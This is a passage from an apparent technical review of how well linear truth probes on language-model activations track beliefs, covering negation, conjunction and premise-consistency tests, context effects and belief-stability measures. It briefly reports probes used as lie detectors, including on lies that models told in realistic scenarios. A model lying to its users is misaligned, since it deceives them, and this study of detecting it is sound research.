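None of this makes consistency tests worthless. Their value depends on how often rival features would pass, and Bayes' rule gives the size of the effect. Suppose that before any test, a researcher gives a probability of 0.2 to the claim that a direction reads the model's beliefs and 0.8 to the claim that it reads some rival feature. Suppose also that a direction for belief would pass the test 90% of the time and a rival 60% of the time. After a pass, the probability of belief is

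(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.6) = 0.18 / 0.66 ≈ 0.27.

The figures are invented, but they make it possible to compare tests.

| Pass rate for belief | Pass rate for rivals | Result | Probability of belief afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.6 | Pass | 0.27 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | Pass | 0.69 |
| 0.9 | 0.6 | Fail | 0.06 |
| 1 | 1 | Pass | 0.20 |

Cutting the rivals' pass rate from 0.6 to 0.1 raises the posterior probability that a direction represents belief far more than any increase in the pass rate for belief could. Even if a direction for belief were certain to pass, a rival pass rate of 0.6 would limit that probability to 0.29. The last row of the table shows a constraint satisfied by construction, which leaves the probability unchanged.

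A failure is more informative than a pass when rivals often pass. If the pass rate is 0.9 for belief and 0.6 for its rivals, a failure reduces the odds of belief to a quarter of what they were, while a pass raises them by only half. Someone who thinks that models have fragmented or irrational beliefs would set the pass rate for belief lower, and a failure would then count for less.

A researcher can multiply the results of several tests only if the tests are independent for each kind of feature, so that knowing a rival passed one test doesn't help predict whether it will pass the next. Five passes, each raising the odds by half, would then take the probability from 0.2 to 0.65. Tests of logic are rarely independent. For example, passing a disjunction test adds no evidence if the probe is already known to obey the negation rule and the conjunction bounds and to give equal readings to equivalent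 sentences. Such a probe must also obey the disjunction bounds, because "A or B" is equivalent to the negation of "not A and not B".

Tests can also overlap because the same rivals pass them all. Suppose half the rivals are coherent stories or characters that pass every logical test, and the other half are cruder features that pass each test 20% of the time. The rivals' average pass rate is still 60%. Suppose also that a direction for belief passes each test 90% of the time, and that the results for belief and for the cruder features are independent across tests.

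| Tests passed | Probability of belief if rivals' results were independent | Probability of belief with half the rivals fully coherent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| 2 | 0.36 | 0.28 |
| 5 | 0.65 | 0.23 |

Passing the first two tests rules out most of the cruder features. Nearly all the remaining rivals are coherent, and passing more tests doesn't make them less likely. It even lowers the probability that the probe reads the model's beliefs, because a direction for belief has about a 41% chance of failing at least one of the five tests, while a coherent story never fails any. A different kind of test, one that coherent stories and characters would usually fail, would do more to identify the model's beliefs than a sixth logical test.

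## Testing truth probes on negation, conjunction and disjunction

Training a probe only on labelled statements doesn't reward consistency, so researchers can use the rules of logic as a held-out test. The first probes trained this way failed on negation, the simplest rule. Researchers still disagree about whether the probes, the models or the sentences caused the failure.

### Negation and the first probes

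In *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, Azaria and Mitchell (2023) collected 6,084 true and false sentences on six topics, including cities, companies and scientific facts. For five of the topics, they made false sentences by taking a value from the wrong row of a table, such as "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 34". They trained a probe, a small neural network with three hidden layers, on five topics and tested it on the sixth, so it couldn't succeed just by learning what true sentences about one topic look like. At the best layer, the probe's accuracy averaged 71% for OPT-6.7B and 83% for Llama 2 7B. OPT-6.7B was 54% accurate when asked directly, with five solved examples in the prompt.

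In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) rebuilt these probes on a larger model, LLaMA 30B. They negated some of the sentences, turning "The earth orbits the sun" into "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". The table gives the probes' accuracy on scientific facts.

| Layer | Affirmative facts | Negated facts, no negations in training | Negated facts, some negations in training |
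|---|---|---|---|
| 52 | 81.0% | 37.3% | 60.1% |
| 56 | 82.1% | 37.3% | 56.8% |
| 60 (last) | 82.6% | 40.8% | 52.6% |

The results in the last column are more damaging because those probes reached only 60% accuracy, even though their training data included the affirmative version of every test sentence and 550 labelled negations about companies.

About half the negated sentences were true, so a probe with no information about them would score 50%. Ambiguous wording can't explain an accuracy of 37%, because it would push accuracy towards 50%, not below it. Levinstein and Herrmann conclude that the probes had learned some other feature that correlates with truth in affirmative sentences. This counts against the probes but leaves open whether the model represents truth consistently, since the probes may have learned the wrong feature out of several in the activations.

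Contrast-consistent search failed differently in the same study. Levinstein and Herrmann trained its probes on pairs of a statement and its negation. The loss was low, between 0.003 and 0.013, but accuracy was 50% to 57%, and 50% is the lowest possible score for this method. The average reading was 0.968 for affirmative sentences and 0.035 for negated ones at the last layer, and 0.990 and 0.012 at layer 56. These probes were detecting the negation. Their readings for a sentence and its negation summed to almost 1, though only about half of the affirmative sentences were true.

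Levinstein and Herrmann normalised the activations, which should have prevented this. But the probes in their published results had a hidden layer of 100 neurons, and such a probe can use differences in the shapes of the affirmative and negated groups even after their averages match. Levinstein and Herrmann expect a better normalisation method to hide the negation, but they doubt that truth would then be the only feature a probe could find.

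They also warn against treating an accurate probe's outputs as the model's credences. Suppose someone's uncle is always wrong about share prices. Reversing his advice gives excellent forecasts, but he doesn't believe those forecasts or use them when he buys shares. Similarly, training a probe on labels rewards it for accurate outputs, whatever the model does with the information.

### How Llama 2 represents negated statements

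To reduce doubts about wording, *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) uses short statements that the models were very likely to understand.

| Dataset | Example or form | Number of statements |
|---|---|---|
| Cities | The city of Sevastopol is in Ukraine. | 1,496 |
| Negated cities | The city of … is not in … | 1,496 |
| Translations | The Spanish word "imaginar" means "to imagine". | 354 |
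| Negated translations | The Spanish word "nariz" does not mean "giraffe". | 354 |
| Number comparisons | Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four. | 1,980 with "larger", 1,980 with "smaller" |
| Conjunctions | It is the case both that … and that … | 1,500 |
| Disjunctions | It is the case either that … or that … | 1,500 |

Negated statements help separate truth from plausibility. After "The city of Paris is not in", Llama 2 70B gives "France" the highest probability of any country, even though that word makes the statement false. Across whole datasets, the correlation between a statement's truth and its log probability was 0.85 for statements about cities and 0.95 for translations, but −0.63 and −0.89 for their negations. A probe that read plausibility would therefore do well on the affirmative statements and badly on the negated ones.

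Marks and Tegmark first looked for activations that the model uses when it judges a statement. They gave it "The city of Chicago is in Canada", preceded by two solved examples, and asked whether the statement was true or false. They then replaced one activation at a time with the corresponding activation from a run in which the statement was about Toronto. Replacing some of the activations at the end of the statement, including at the full stop, moved the answer towards "TRUE". They trained their probes on these activations.

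True and false statements about cities separated along a clear direction in Llama 2 13B's activations, and so did their negations. The two directions were opposite in early layers, at right angles some layers later, and roughly aligned by layer 15. Model size had a similar effect on number comparisons. The directions separating true from false statements were opposite for "larger" and "smaller" comparisons in the 13B model, but the same in the 70B model.

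Marks and Tegmark suggest that early layers represent something like close association, such as whether a city and a country go together, and that later layers add a more abstract feature that matches truth in both affirmative and negated statements. If so, a model can fail a negation test at one layer and pass it at another, as Poulis and colleagues' newer Llama model did. A failure at one layer therefore can't show that the whole model lacks a consistent representation.

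Training on statements and their opposites also improved transfer between datasets. Probes trained on cities and negated cities did better than probes trained on cities alone, mostly because they did better on negated translations. Probes trained on number comparisons transferred well to translations in both the 13B and 70B models, whichever fitting method Marks and Tegmark used. As a control, they trained probes to tell likely text from unlikely text. On datasets where truth and probability diverge, those probes identified true statements less accurately than chance. Plausibility therefore can't explain the results, but the truth probes could still be detecting whether a statement is commonly believed.

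Marks and Tegmark also compared fitting methods by intervening on the model. Logistic regression can tilt away from the truth direction when another feature overlaps with it, because the tilt separates the training statements by a wider margin. Mass-mean probing avoids the tilt by using the plain difference between the averages. To measure an intervention, they recorded D, the probability of "TRUE" minus the probability of "FALSE", when the model judged a translation. They then moved the activations of false statements along the probe's direction and calculated

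effect = (D after the shift − D for false statements) / (D for true statements − D for false statements).

If D averages −0.6 for false statements and 0.4 for true ones, a shift that raises the false ones to 0.25 has an effect of 0.85/1 = 0.85. An effect of 0 means no change, and an effect of 1 means the shift raises the average for false statements to the average for true ones.

| Training data | Method | 13B, false to true | 13B, true to false | 70B, false to true | 70B, true to false |
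|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | Mass-mean | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.89 |
| Cities and negated cities | Mass-mean | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| Cities and negated cities | Logistic regression | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| Cities and negated cities | Contrast-consistent search | 0.31 | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.96 |
| Both number comparisons | Mass-mean | 0.26 | 0.53 | 0.66 | 1.03 |
| Likely and unlikely text | Mass-mean | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.27 |

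A direction learned from statements about cities changed the model's true/false answers about Spanish vocabulary, which is good evidence that the model uses something general. The last row weakens the case that it uses truth, because a direction for likely text also had a large effect despite being a poor classifier of truth. Marks and Tegmark point to the 0.95 correlation between truth and probability in the test statements. Repeating the intervention on negated translations, where the correlation is −0.89, would separate the effects of truth and probability much better.

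### Two directions instead of one

Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, explain the negation failures by saying that truth occupies a plane in activation space, not a single line. One axis of the plane is a general truth direction, on which true statements score high whatever their polarity. On the other, a polarity-sensitive direction, true statements score high if they are affirmative and low if they are negated. Vicidomini (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*, calculates both from two differences between averages:

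t_A = average of true affirmative statements − average of false affirmative statements

t_N = average of true negated statements − average of false negated statements

The general direction is proportional to t_A + t_N, and the polarity-sensitive direction to t_A − t_N.

An invented example shows how a probe trained only on affirmative sentences goes wrong. Suppose that a true sentence adds 1 along the general direction and a false one subtracts 1, and that the polarity-sensitive value is 2 or −2. The average true affirmative activation minus the average false one is (1, 2) − (−1, −2) = (2, 4). Using this difference as the probe, scaled down to (0.6, 1.2), gives the scores and readings below.

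| Sentence | True? | General | Polarity-sensitive | Score, 0.6 × general + 1.2 × polarity-sensitive | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | Yes | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0.95 |
| Paris is in Spain | No | −1 | −2 | −3 | 0.05 |
| Paris is not in Spain | Yes | 1 | −2 | −1.8 | 0.14 |
| Paris is not in France | No | −1 | 2 | 1.8 | 0.86 |

The probe classifies both affirmative sentences correctly and both negated ones incorrectly. Its readings for "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France" sum to 1.81. If the training data include all four sentences, the true ones average (1, 0) and the false ones average (−1, 0), so the polarity-sensitive part cancels out. A probe trained on these data uses only the general direction and classifies all four correctly.

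The table also shows why the second direction looks like a measure of association between the city and the country. Its value is 2 in both sentences about Paris and France and −2 in both about Paris and Spain. In datasets like these, a "polarity-sensitive truth direction" is the same as a direction for that association.

Whether the affirmative probe fails depends on which component is larger. If the general component has size g and the polarity-sensitive component has size s, the probe's score for a true negated sentence is proportional to g² − s². The score is negative when s is larger, zero when they are equal and positive when g is larger. The cosine of the angle between t_A and t_N is (g² − s²)/(g² + s²), so it has the same sign as the score. Marks and Tegmark saw opposite, perpendicular and then aligned directions in successive layers. The formula gives this sequence if the polarity-sensitive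 component starts out larger and the general component overtakes it.

Vicidomini's 2026 replication used Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small model from a different family. It reports AUROC, the probability that a random true statement scores above a random false one. Guessing gives 0.5. A direction fitted to affirmative facts scored 0.981 on affirmative statements and 0.079 on negated ones, an almost complete reversal. The general direction scored 0.954 on the negated ones. The cosine between t_A and t_N was −0.415. If the two are equally long, the polarity-sensitive component is about 1.6 times the size of the general one. The failure in this case suggests a problem with the training data, because another direction through the same activations passes.

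Searching without labels would have given a worse result. Vicidomini took pairs of true and false statements, some affirmative and some negated, and found the direction along which the pairs differed most. That direction had a cosine similarity of 0.959 with the polarity-sensitive direction and only 0.157 with the general one.

Bürger and colleagues built a classifier from the two-direction account and trained it on simple affirmative and negated statements. *Truth is Universal* reports that it was 94% accurate on simple statements and 95% accurate on lies that a model told in 52 scenarios that were more realistic. On those lies, logistic regression was 79% accurate and contrast-consistent search was 73% accurate. The same two-dimensional structure appeared in versions of Llama 2 13B, Llama 3 8B and Gemma 7B. A reader asked whether the general direction might be a mixture of narrower features,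 such as one that works only at the end of a sentence. The reply was that nobody can test every possible change of setting, but that the direction also works on new topics and at other punctuation marks.

Representing truth may take more than two directions. *From Directions to Cones* (Yu, Bulusu and colleagues, 2025) describes truth with a cone, the set of all mixtures of several directions with no negative weights. Its interventions reliably flipped the responses of several model families to factual statements. If truth is represented this way, a single direction could fail a logical test that the model's full representation of truth would pass. Vicidomini's results also fit this account. On a combination of two quite different datasets, the best single direction scored 0.638, while a probe free to use every dimension scored 0.841. This gap is a problem for Herrmann and Levinstein's uniformity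 criterion if the criterion requires one direction for all subjects.

### Blaming the model

Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, argue that Levinstein and Herrmann misidentified the cause of the failure. They trained four kinds of probe on affirmative statements about six topics and tested them on the statements' negations. Three were linear: logistic regression, mass-mean, and a support vector machine, which separates true statements from false ones by the widest margin. The fourth was a small neural network like Azaria and Mitchell's. They tested eight Llama models, four base and their chat or instruction-tuned versions, and counted a topic as a success if AUROC was above 0.5.

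| Model | Topics passed, out of 6 |
|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, base and chat | 0 |
| Llama 2 13B, base and chat | 4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, base and instruction-tuned | 4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, base | 5 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, instruction-tuned | 6 |

From Llama 2 13B Chat upwards, the kind of probe made almost no difference. Bao and colleagues conclude that the inconsistency lies in weaker models, and that simple probes are enough to find a consistent truth direction where one exists. As a control, they also tested probes on a copy of Llama 3.1 8B with random weights. AUROC was between 0.50 and 0.58, compared with 1.0 for the trained weights, so the probes had not created the separation by themselves.

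The weak point of the argument is that all four probes were trained on the same affirmative data. On the two-direction account, all four would pick up the larger component, so their agreement doesn't show that the general component is missing. Bürger and colleagues found a general direction in Llama 2 13B, one of the models that failed on two topics here. Bao and colleagues do show that, in more capable models, a probe depends less on its training data to generalise to negation. This is a finding about the models, and it is encouraging because the largest of them dates from 2024.

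Their criterion for success is easy to meet. An affirmative probe gets an AUROC above 0.5 whenever the general component, g, exceeds the other component, s, however slightly. Suppose the sizes in the example were swapped, so that the general component was 2 and the other 1. The probe would then rank every sentence correctly and pass with an AUROC of 1. But it would give 0.95 to "Paris is in France" and 0.14 to "Paris is not in France", which sum to 1.09 rather than 1.

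A probe can also violate the probability axioms by much more and still rank true statements above false ones. A probe that gave 0.9 to "Paris is in France", 0.6 to "Paris is in Spain", 0.8 to "Paris is not in Spain" and 0.5 to "Paris is not in France" would have an AUROC of 1 on both the affirmative pair and the negated pair. But its readings for each statement and its negation would sum to 1.4 instead of 1. AUROC depends only on the order of the readings within one set of sentences, while the axioms constrain their values across sets.

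Bao and colleagues next trained probes on single statements, affirmative and negated, and tested them on conjunctions and disjunctions in Llama 3.1 8B. All four probes scored above 0.5 on every topic. This held-out test is harder because the training data contained neither "and" nor "or", but a score above 0.5 may not mean that a probe combined the two halves of a statement. In Marks and Tegmark's conjunctions, each half is true with probability 1/√2, or about 0.71, so that the whole is true half the time. A probe that responded only to the truth of the second half would accept every true conjunction and about 41% of the false ones, giving an AUROC of 0.79. The same figure holds for their disjunctions. With data built in these proportions, only a score well above 0.79 would suggest that a probe had combined the two halves.

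Disjunctions gave weaker results than conjunctions on three topics: animals, chemical elements and Spanish translations. Bao and colleagues suggest that "or" is harder for the model to interpret. Another possible explanation is that English speakers sometimes use "either … or" to mean "one but not both". With Marks and Tegmark's proportions, both halves are true in about 17% of the true disjunctions, so this interpretation could lower the score somewhat but couldn't explain a large drop. A direct test would compare the probe's readings when both halves are true with its readings when exactly one is. It would also check the bounds, for example whether "A or B" ever gets a lower reading than A.

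The same probes also transferred to question answering. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, they did better than chance and generally had a higher AUROC than probes trained on MMLU itself. Wrong answers in earlier examples made little difference. Bao and colleagues also sampled 20 answers from the model to each of a set of trivia questions, and 55.3% of the answers were correct. The probe accepted 80.3% of all the answers, and 64.1% of those it accepted were correct, so only about 20% of the rejected answers were correct. These results show that the probe detects more than the format of its training sentences, but they are evidence of accuracy, not of coherence.

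Some failures come from ignorance rather than inconsistency. A model with no idea whether a statement is true should give a probability of 0.5 to both the statement and its negation, which is coherent but looks like failure in a test of accuracy. Vicidomini estimated how much the Qwen model knew by asking it to complete sentences. The single direction scored 0.938 on common facts that the model could complete, and 0.792 on a dataset where it completed only 32% of the facts correctly. Researchers can avoid confusing the two by first checking that the model knows the affirmative facts.

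The token at which activations are read can also affect the result. Vicidomini uses the full stop, which is the same in the true and the false sentence. Without the full stop, the last token is the answer itself, and the probe could separate true from false slightly better than chance (0.534) even before the model's first layer. Levinstein and Herrmann use the last word instead. Their initial tests found little difference between the two, so the choice of token probably doesn't explain their negation results.

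Levinstein and Herrmann list "true and commonly believed" among the rivals to truth that a probe could track and still pass all these tests. On familiar facts, a probe tracking this property would give the same readings as one tracking truth. But an obscure truth is not commonly believed, and its negation is not true, so the probe would give both a reading near 0, and the sum would be near 0 instead of 1. Researchers could therefore rule out this rival by running negation tests on little-known facts that the model can nevertheless recall.

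### False and impossible statements

A conjunction can be false because of the facts or because of its logical form. "Paris is in Spain and Rome is in Italy" is false because Paris is not in Spain. "Paris is in France and Paris is not in France" would be false wherever Paris was, so its probability must be 0 under the probability axioms.

*When Language Describes the Impossible* (Lee, 2026) studies how Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, represents the second kind. Lee started with 17 philosophical cases, such as an object that is entirely red and not red at the same time. For each case, Lee wrote three rewordings and a coherent control, such as an object that is red on one side only. The model then labeled each of the 85 statements as coherent, contradictory, paradoxical or underdetermined. It chose the expected label 55% of the time and labeled 58 of the statements paradoxical, including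 half of the direct contradictions and 8 of the 17 coherent controls.

A linear probe on the model's activations distinguished coherent statements from the rest better than the model's own answers did. On cases outside its training data, the probe had a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on the two groups) of 0.79, compared with 0.67 for the answers. Classifiers that used only the length or wording of the statements scored at most 0.54. A second probe, trained to predict whether the model would call a statement coherent, scored 0.92. The gap between 0.67 and 0.79 suggests that some of the model's mistakes arise when it chooses a label, after its activations already distinguish the incoherent statements. Wording could still explain the gap, however, because all of the coherent statements were controls and none of the others were.

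Lee points out that a false statement can be internally coherent, so a probe could track coherence instead of truth. Testing the probe on both coherent and self-contradictory falsehoods can distinguish the two. A probe that tracked coherence would give "Paris is in Spain" a high reading, because the sentence doesn't contradict itself. A probe that tracked association might give a high reading to "Paris is in France and Paris is not in France", because both halves pair Paris with France. A truth probe should give both sentences low readings.

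## Testing whether truth probes respond coherently to context

The rules for "not", "and" and "or" apply even to sentences read on their own. The premise rules test whether a probe's readings also respond properly to evidence. Adding the premise that four children are playing in some water should raise the reading for "The children are wet", while adding the premise that plasma is a state of matter should not change it.

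### Premises and conditional probability

Conditional probability sets the standard for such a test. For a hypothesis H and a premise Q,

P(H given Q) = P(H and Q) / P(Q).

The probability of H given Q, written P(H | Q), is P(H and Q) divided by P(Q). It equals 1 if Q entails H, because "H and Q" is then exactly as probable as Q. It equals 0 if Q contradicts H, and P(H) if Q is irrelevant to H.

P(H) must also lie between P(H given Q) and P(H given not Q), because it is a weighted average of the two:

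P(H) = P(Q) × P(H given Q) + P(not Q) × P(H given not Q).

A premise and its denial can't both raise the probability of the same hypothesis. Suppose the probability that some children are playing in water is 0.4. If they are, they are certain to be wet, and if they aren't, the probability that they are wet is 0.25. The overall probability that they are wet is then 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.25 = 0.55. Learning that they are playing in water raises it to 1, and learning that they aren't lowers it to 0.25.

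A model can read a premise without learning that it is true, because the text may be wrong. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) judges a change of answer by the support available at the time, not by whether the new answer is correct, because credible evidence can be misleading and an unsupported assertion can happen to be true. A coherence test therefore needs some assumption about how far the model should trust the premise.

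### Four error scores

Schouten and colleagues tested the 7-billion and 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2, and OLMo 7B before and after instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests. They used two datasets. SNLI contains statements about pictures that the model can't see, such as the one about the children. EntailmentBank contains school science questions with facts that support the right answer. For a question about when New York has its shortest period of daylight, the premises are that New York is in the northern hemisphere and that December falls in winter there. The answer "December" follows from these premises, and "June" contradicts them.

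Each prompt calls the premise "correct" or "incorrect" and then does the same for the hypothesis. Schouten and colleagues compared the probe's reading for the hypothesis in five versions of the prompt:

- n: no premise
- a: the premise, affirmed as correct
- d: the premise, denied as incorrect
- u: an unrelated premise
- r: a premise whose letters are random

The premise effect, a − n, is the change in the reading after the affirmed premise. If the reading rises from 0.50 to 0.75, the premise effect is 0.25. The four error scores measure other changes as multiples of the premise effect, so probes that react strongly can be compared with probes that react weakly. In the table, abs means absolute value.

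| Score | Formula | Zero if |
|---|---|---|
| E1 | abs(r − n) / abs(a − n) | random letters change nothing |
| E2 | abs(u − n) / abs(a − n) | an unrelated premise changes nothing |
| E3 | max{(d − n) / (a − n), 0} | denying the premise never pushes the reading the same way as affirming it |
| E4 | abs(d − a) / abs(a − n) | denying the premise has the same effect as affirming it |

E3 and E4 correspond to opposite policies. A model that accepts what the text says should treat a denied premise as false, which gives an E3 of zero, while a model that relies on its own belief about the premise should ignore the words "correct" and "incorrect", which gives an E4 of zero. No probe that reacts to premises can score zero on both. Let x = (d − n)/(a − n), the effect of denying the premise as a multiple of the effect of affirming it. Then E3 is max{x, 0} and E4 is abs(x − 1). For example, if x is 0.4,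 the scores are 0.4 and 0.6. Their sum is 1 for any x from 0 to 1, and larger otherwise.

A sum above 1 can be reasonable, depending on x. If x is negative, denying the premise moves the reading in the opposite direction from affirming it, which is reasonable for a model that trusts the text. If x is above 1, denying the premise moves the reading further than affirming it does, which is unreasonable under either policy.

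Neither policy is incoherent. As Bao and colleagues point out, following a false passage is acceptable when the task is to answer from the passage, but not when the task is to state facts. But the choice matters for the claim that a probe reads beliefs. If a prompt asserts that Paris is in Spain, the probe's reading for "The Eiffel Tower is in Spain" should be high if the model merely supposes this, but not if it keeps its own belief about Paris. A probe can therefore score well on E1, E2 and E3 by reading what follows from the text so far, whether or not the model believes it.

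### How the readings moved

Schouten and colleagues trained one logistic regression probe on layer 16 of the smaller Llama model, using hypotheses without premises. Its accuracy on EntailmentBank was 93%.

| Hypothesis | Premise affirmed | Premise denied | No premise (all hypotheses) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entailed | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.50 |
| Contradicted | 0.24 | 0.41 | 0.50 |

Affirmed premises moved the readings strongly and in the right directions, although the probe was trained without premises. Measured from 0.50, the reading for entailed hypotheses rose by 0.28 when the premise was affirmed and by 0.09 when it was denied. The ratio of these increases is x = 0.09/0.28 = 0.32, which gives an E3 of 0.32 and an E4 of 0.68.

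The published scores are 0.21 and 1.36. They differ partly because they are averages of the ratios for individual items, and partly because 0.50 is the average reading for right and wrong answers together. A probe that partly tracks the right answer would start higher on entailed hypotheses. If it started at 0.60, for example, denying the premise would lower the reading by 0.01, giving an E3 of 0 and an E4 of about 1.06. The published scores therefore fit a probe whose readings depend more on what the prompt asserts than on whether the model believes the premise.

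The scores for irrelevant text were worse. E1 was 1.04 and E2 was 0.90, so by this measure random letters and unrelated premises moved the readings about as much as relevant premises did. The measure may exaggerate the problem, because items with a small premise effect can have very large ratios. Suppose a relevant premise moves one item's reading by 0.50 and an unrelated premise moves it by 0.05, while for a second item the changes are 0.02 and 0.038. The ratios are 0.1 and 1.9, which average 1, even though the relevant premises moved the readings by 0.52 in total and the unrelated ones by only 0.088. Schouten and colleagues leave out the most extreme scores, which reduces this distortion but may not remove it.

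Some of the "unrelated" premises were slightly relevant. For a question about why fog reduces visibility, the premises included the statement that clouds and dust block visible light. That relevance could explain a probe's response to these premises, but not a response to random letters.

Including affirmed premises in the training data roughly halved the errors. The best logistic regression probe trained this way had an E1 of 0.52 and an E2 of 0.58 on the same dataset. Training rewarded the probe for responding to relevant premises, so its strong response to them is weaker evidence, but its better behaviour with irrelevant text is a held-out result. Using a larger model didn't reliably reduce the errors. For logistic regression probes trained without premises, E1 on EntailmentBank rose from 1.04 to 1.80 in the 13-billion-parameter model, while on SNLI it fell from 0.99 to 0.53.

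Part of the problem probably comes from the model itself. Schouten and colleagues also calculated the scores from the probabilities that the smaller Llama model gave to the words "correct" and "incorrect". On EntailmentBank, E1 was 0.96 and E2 was 0.90, much the same as for the probe. Newer models also update imperfectly when they state probabilities in words. *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026) found that the stated probabilities moved in the right direction on average, but that 7% to 29% of relevant sentences left them unchanged.

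In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) suggest why an unrelated premise might matter. They trained a very small model on data in which true statements tended to appear with other true statements, and false ones with false ones. A direction separating true from false emerged in its activations. If larger models learn from the same pattern, an unrelated true premise could raise the probe's reading for a hypothesis by making the whole text look reliable. The higher reading would then reflect a sensible inference about the source rather than a failure of coherence. Random letters might lower the reading by making the source look unreliable, though nobody has shown that this explains the E1 scores.

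A clearer failure appeared on SNLI, where one logistic regression probe trained without premises gave entailed hypotheses an average reading of 0.67 after an affirmed premise and 0.71 after a denied one. Contradicted hypotheses averaged 0.31 and 0.28. Denying the premise moved the readings in the same directions as affirming it, and slightly further. Schouten and colleagues link this to a known flaw in SNLI, where a hypothesis's wording often reveals whether it fits the premise. Another probe was 63% accurate on SNLI but hardly responded to premises, so accuracy on a dataset with premises doesn't show that a probe takes them into account.

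In the later layers of OLMo, instruction tuning increased E4 errors relative to E3 errors, so the probe readings depended more on whether the prompt called the premise correct. In the smaller Llama model, the premises affected the readings at every layer where the probes beat chance on EntailmentBank. Researchers therefore can't assume that a model has a layer where the credences are unaffected by the surrounding text.

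### Changing the premise inside the model

Schouten and colleagues tested whether the larger Llama model uses the direction when it draws an inference. They left the text unchanged but, in layers 8 to 14, shifted the premise's activations at the word "correct" and the full stop after it towards the false end of the direction. The shift equalled the distance between the average true and average false activations. They then used the same direction to probe the hypothesis.

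Readings for entailed hypotheses fell and readings for contradicted ones rose, as they should if the model had become less confident in the premise. These opposite movements suggest that the model combined the shifted premise with its relation to the hypothesis. If the shift had merely spread from the premise to the words after it, both readings would have fallen.

The largest change was a drop of about ten percentage points for entailed hypotheses. Replacing "correct" with "incorrect" in the premise lowered the average reading for these hypotheses in the same model by 9 to 28 points, depending on the probe. The direction therefore has a noticeable effect but is probably only one of several routes by which the premise affects the hypothesis. Logistic regression directions had less effect than mass-mean directions or those from a new variant of contrast-consistent search.

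### When context turns the direction

A fixed probe could give incoherent readings because the model represents truth along a different direction when it is given context. In *How Context Shapes Truth*, Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma (2026) measured this in four models with 3 to 12 billion parameters. They instructed each model to support or refute a statement, with and without a relevant passage. For each statement, they subtracted the activation for the false response from the activation for the true one, which gave one truth vector with context and one without. They measured the angle between the two vectors and compared their lengths.

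The vectors were nearly at right angles in the early layers. The angle between them was smallest in the middle layers but never fell to zero. Context usually made the vector longer, so true and false responses were further apart. Passages that contradicted what the model had learned in training turned the vector more than passages that agreed with it. Relevant passages generally changed the vector more than irrelevant ones, mainly in direction for the larger models and in length for the smaller ones.

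If the vector turned by 60 degrees without changing length, the separation that a fixed probe detects would halve, since cos 60° = 0.5. This would look like a loss of confidence even though only the vector's direction had changed. However, each of these vectors comes from a single statement and a prompt that dictates the answer, so the angles may not apply to a probe fitted to many statements.

If researchers fit a new probe for each context, differences between the probes may come from the fitting. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) recommends first testing one fixed direction in every condition and reporting those results alongside those from the refitted probes.

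### Redefining which statements count as true

The difference between changing the context and changing the probe is central to P-StaT, a test that Dies, Maynard and colleagues describe in *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2025). They used true and false statements about cities, medicines and words, along with statements that are neither true nor false of the real world. Some of these are about well-known fiction, such as the claim that Bikini Bottom is in the Pacific Ocean, and others use invented names, such as "The city of Norminsk is located in Jamoates."

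The test treats one group of these extra statements as true and measures how many real truths stop counting as true. If 600 true statements count as true beforehand and 60 of them do not afterwards, the retraction rate is 0.10. Dies, Maynard and colleagues ran a probe version and a prompt version of this test on 21 models. In the probe version, they relabelled the extra statements as true and retrained a linear probe on the same activations. In the prompt version, they placed 100 of the extra statements before a question asking the model whether a real statement was true, false or neither.

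| Subject | Prompt with invented statements | Prompt with fictional statements | Retrained probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 0.51–0.53 | 0.17–0.27 | below 0.02 |
| Words | 0.49–0.67 | 0.29–0.34 | below 0.08 |

These are median retraction rates across models, and the ranges cover two versions of each set of statements. Results were similar with fewer added statements and with a different baseline prompt.

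The probe version tests whether a retrained probe can put the extra statements on the true side of its boundary while keeping the real truths there. It doesn't test whether the model's beliefs are stable, because the extra statements are never in the model's context and its activations for the real statements don't change. The result depends on how the activations are arranged, but also on how flexible the probe is, and linear probes with thousands of weights are very flexible. A low retraction rate is therefore weak evidence of a stable belief.

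The prompt version does test the model, since the model's answers change. But claims about Norminsk have no bearing on where Surat is, so these retractions are another case of irrelevant text having an effect. Neither version measures how a fixed probe's readings change when the statements are added, which would be the closest equivalent of Schouten and colleagues' test.

### Conditional readings with three truth values

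In *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026) later put each statement in the context of others. They adapted an idea from the philosopher Hannes Leitgeb, who holds that a belief should remain sufficiently probable given anything else the believer doesn't reject. Their measure, graded belief stability, is the share of these other statements that leave the belief's probability above a threshold. If a model doesn't reject 1,000 other statements and a belief stays above the threshold given 880 of them, the belief's stability is 0.88.

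They tested 12 instruction-tuned models with 3 to 72 billion parameters, using the real and invented statements from the same three subjects. For each statement, a probe gave probabilities of "true", "false" and "neither" that summed to 1. They counted the statement as a belief if "true" was the most probable, a disbelief if "false" was, and a suspended belief if "neither" was. For each model and subject, the threshold was the lowest probability of "true" among the model's beliefs about that subject.

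To estimate the probability of a belief P given another statement x, they fed the model the sentence "Given x, P" and applied a second probe to its activations. They trained this probe on 6,750 conditional sentences, each labelled true, false or neither. A sentence got the same label as P unless x was false, in which case it was labelled neither.

This rule determines when three sets of readings are consistent with one another. T, F and N are the probabilities of true, false and neither, and C is the conditional sentence.

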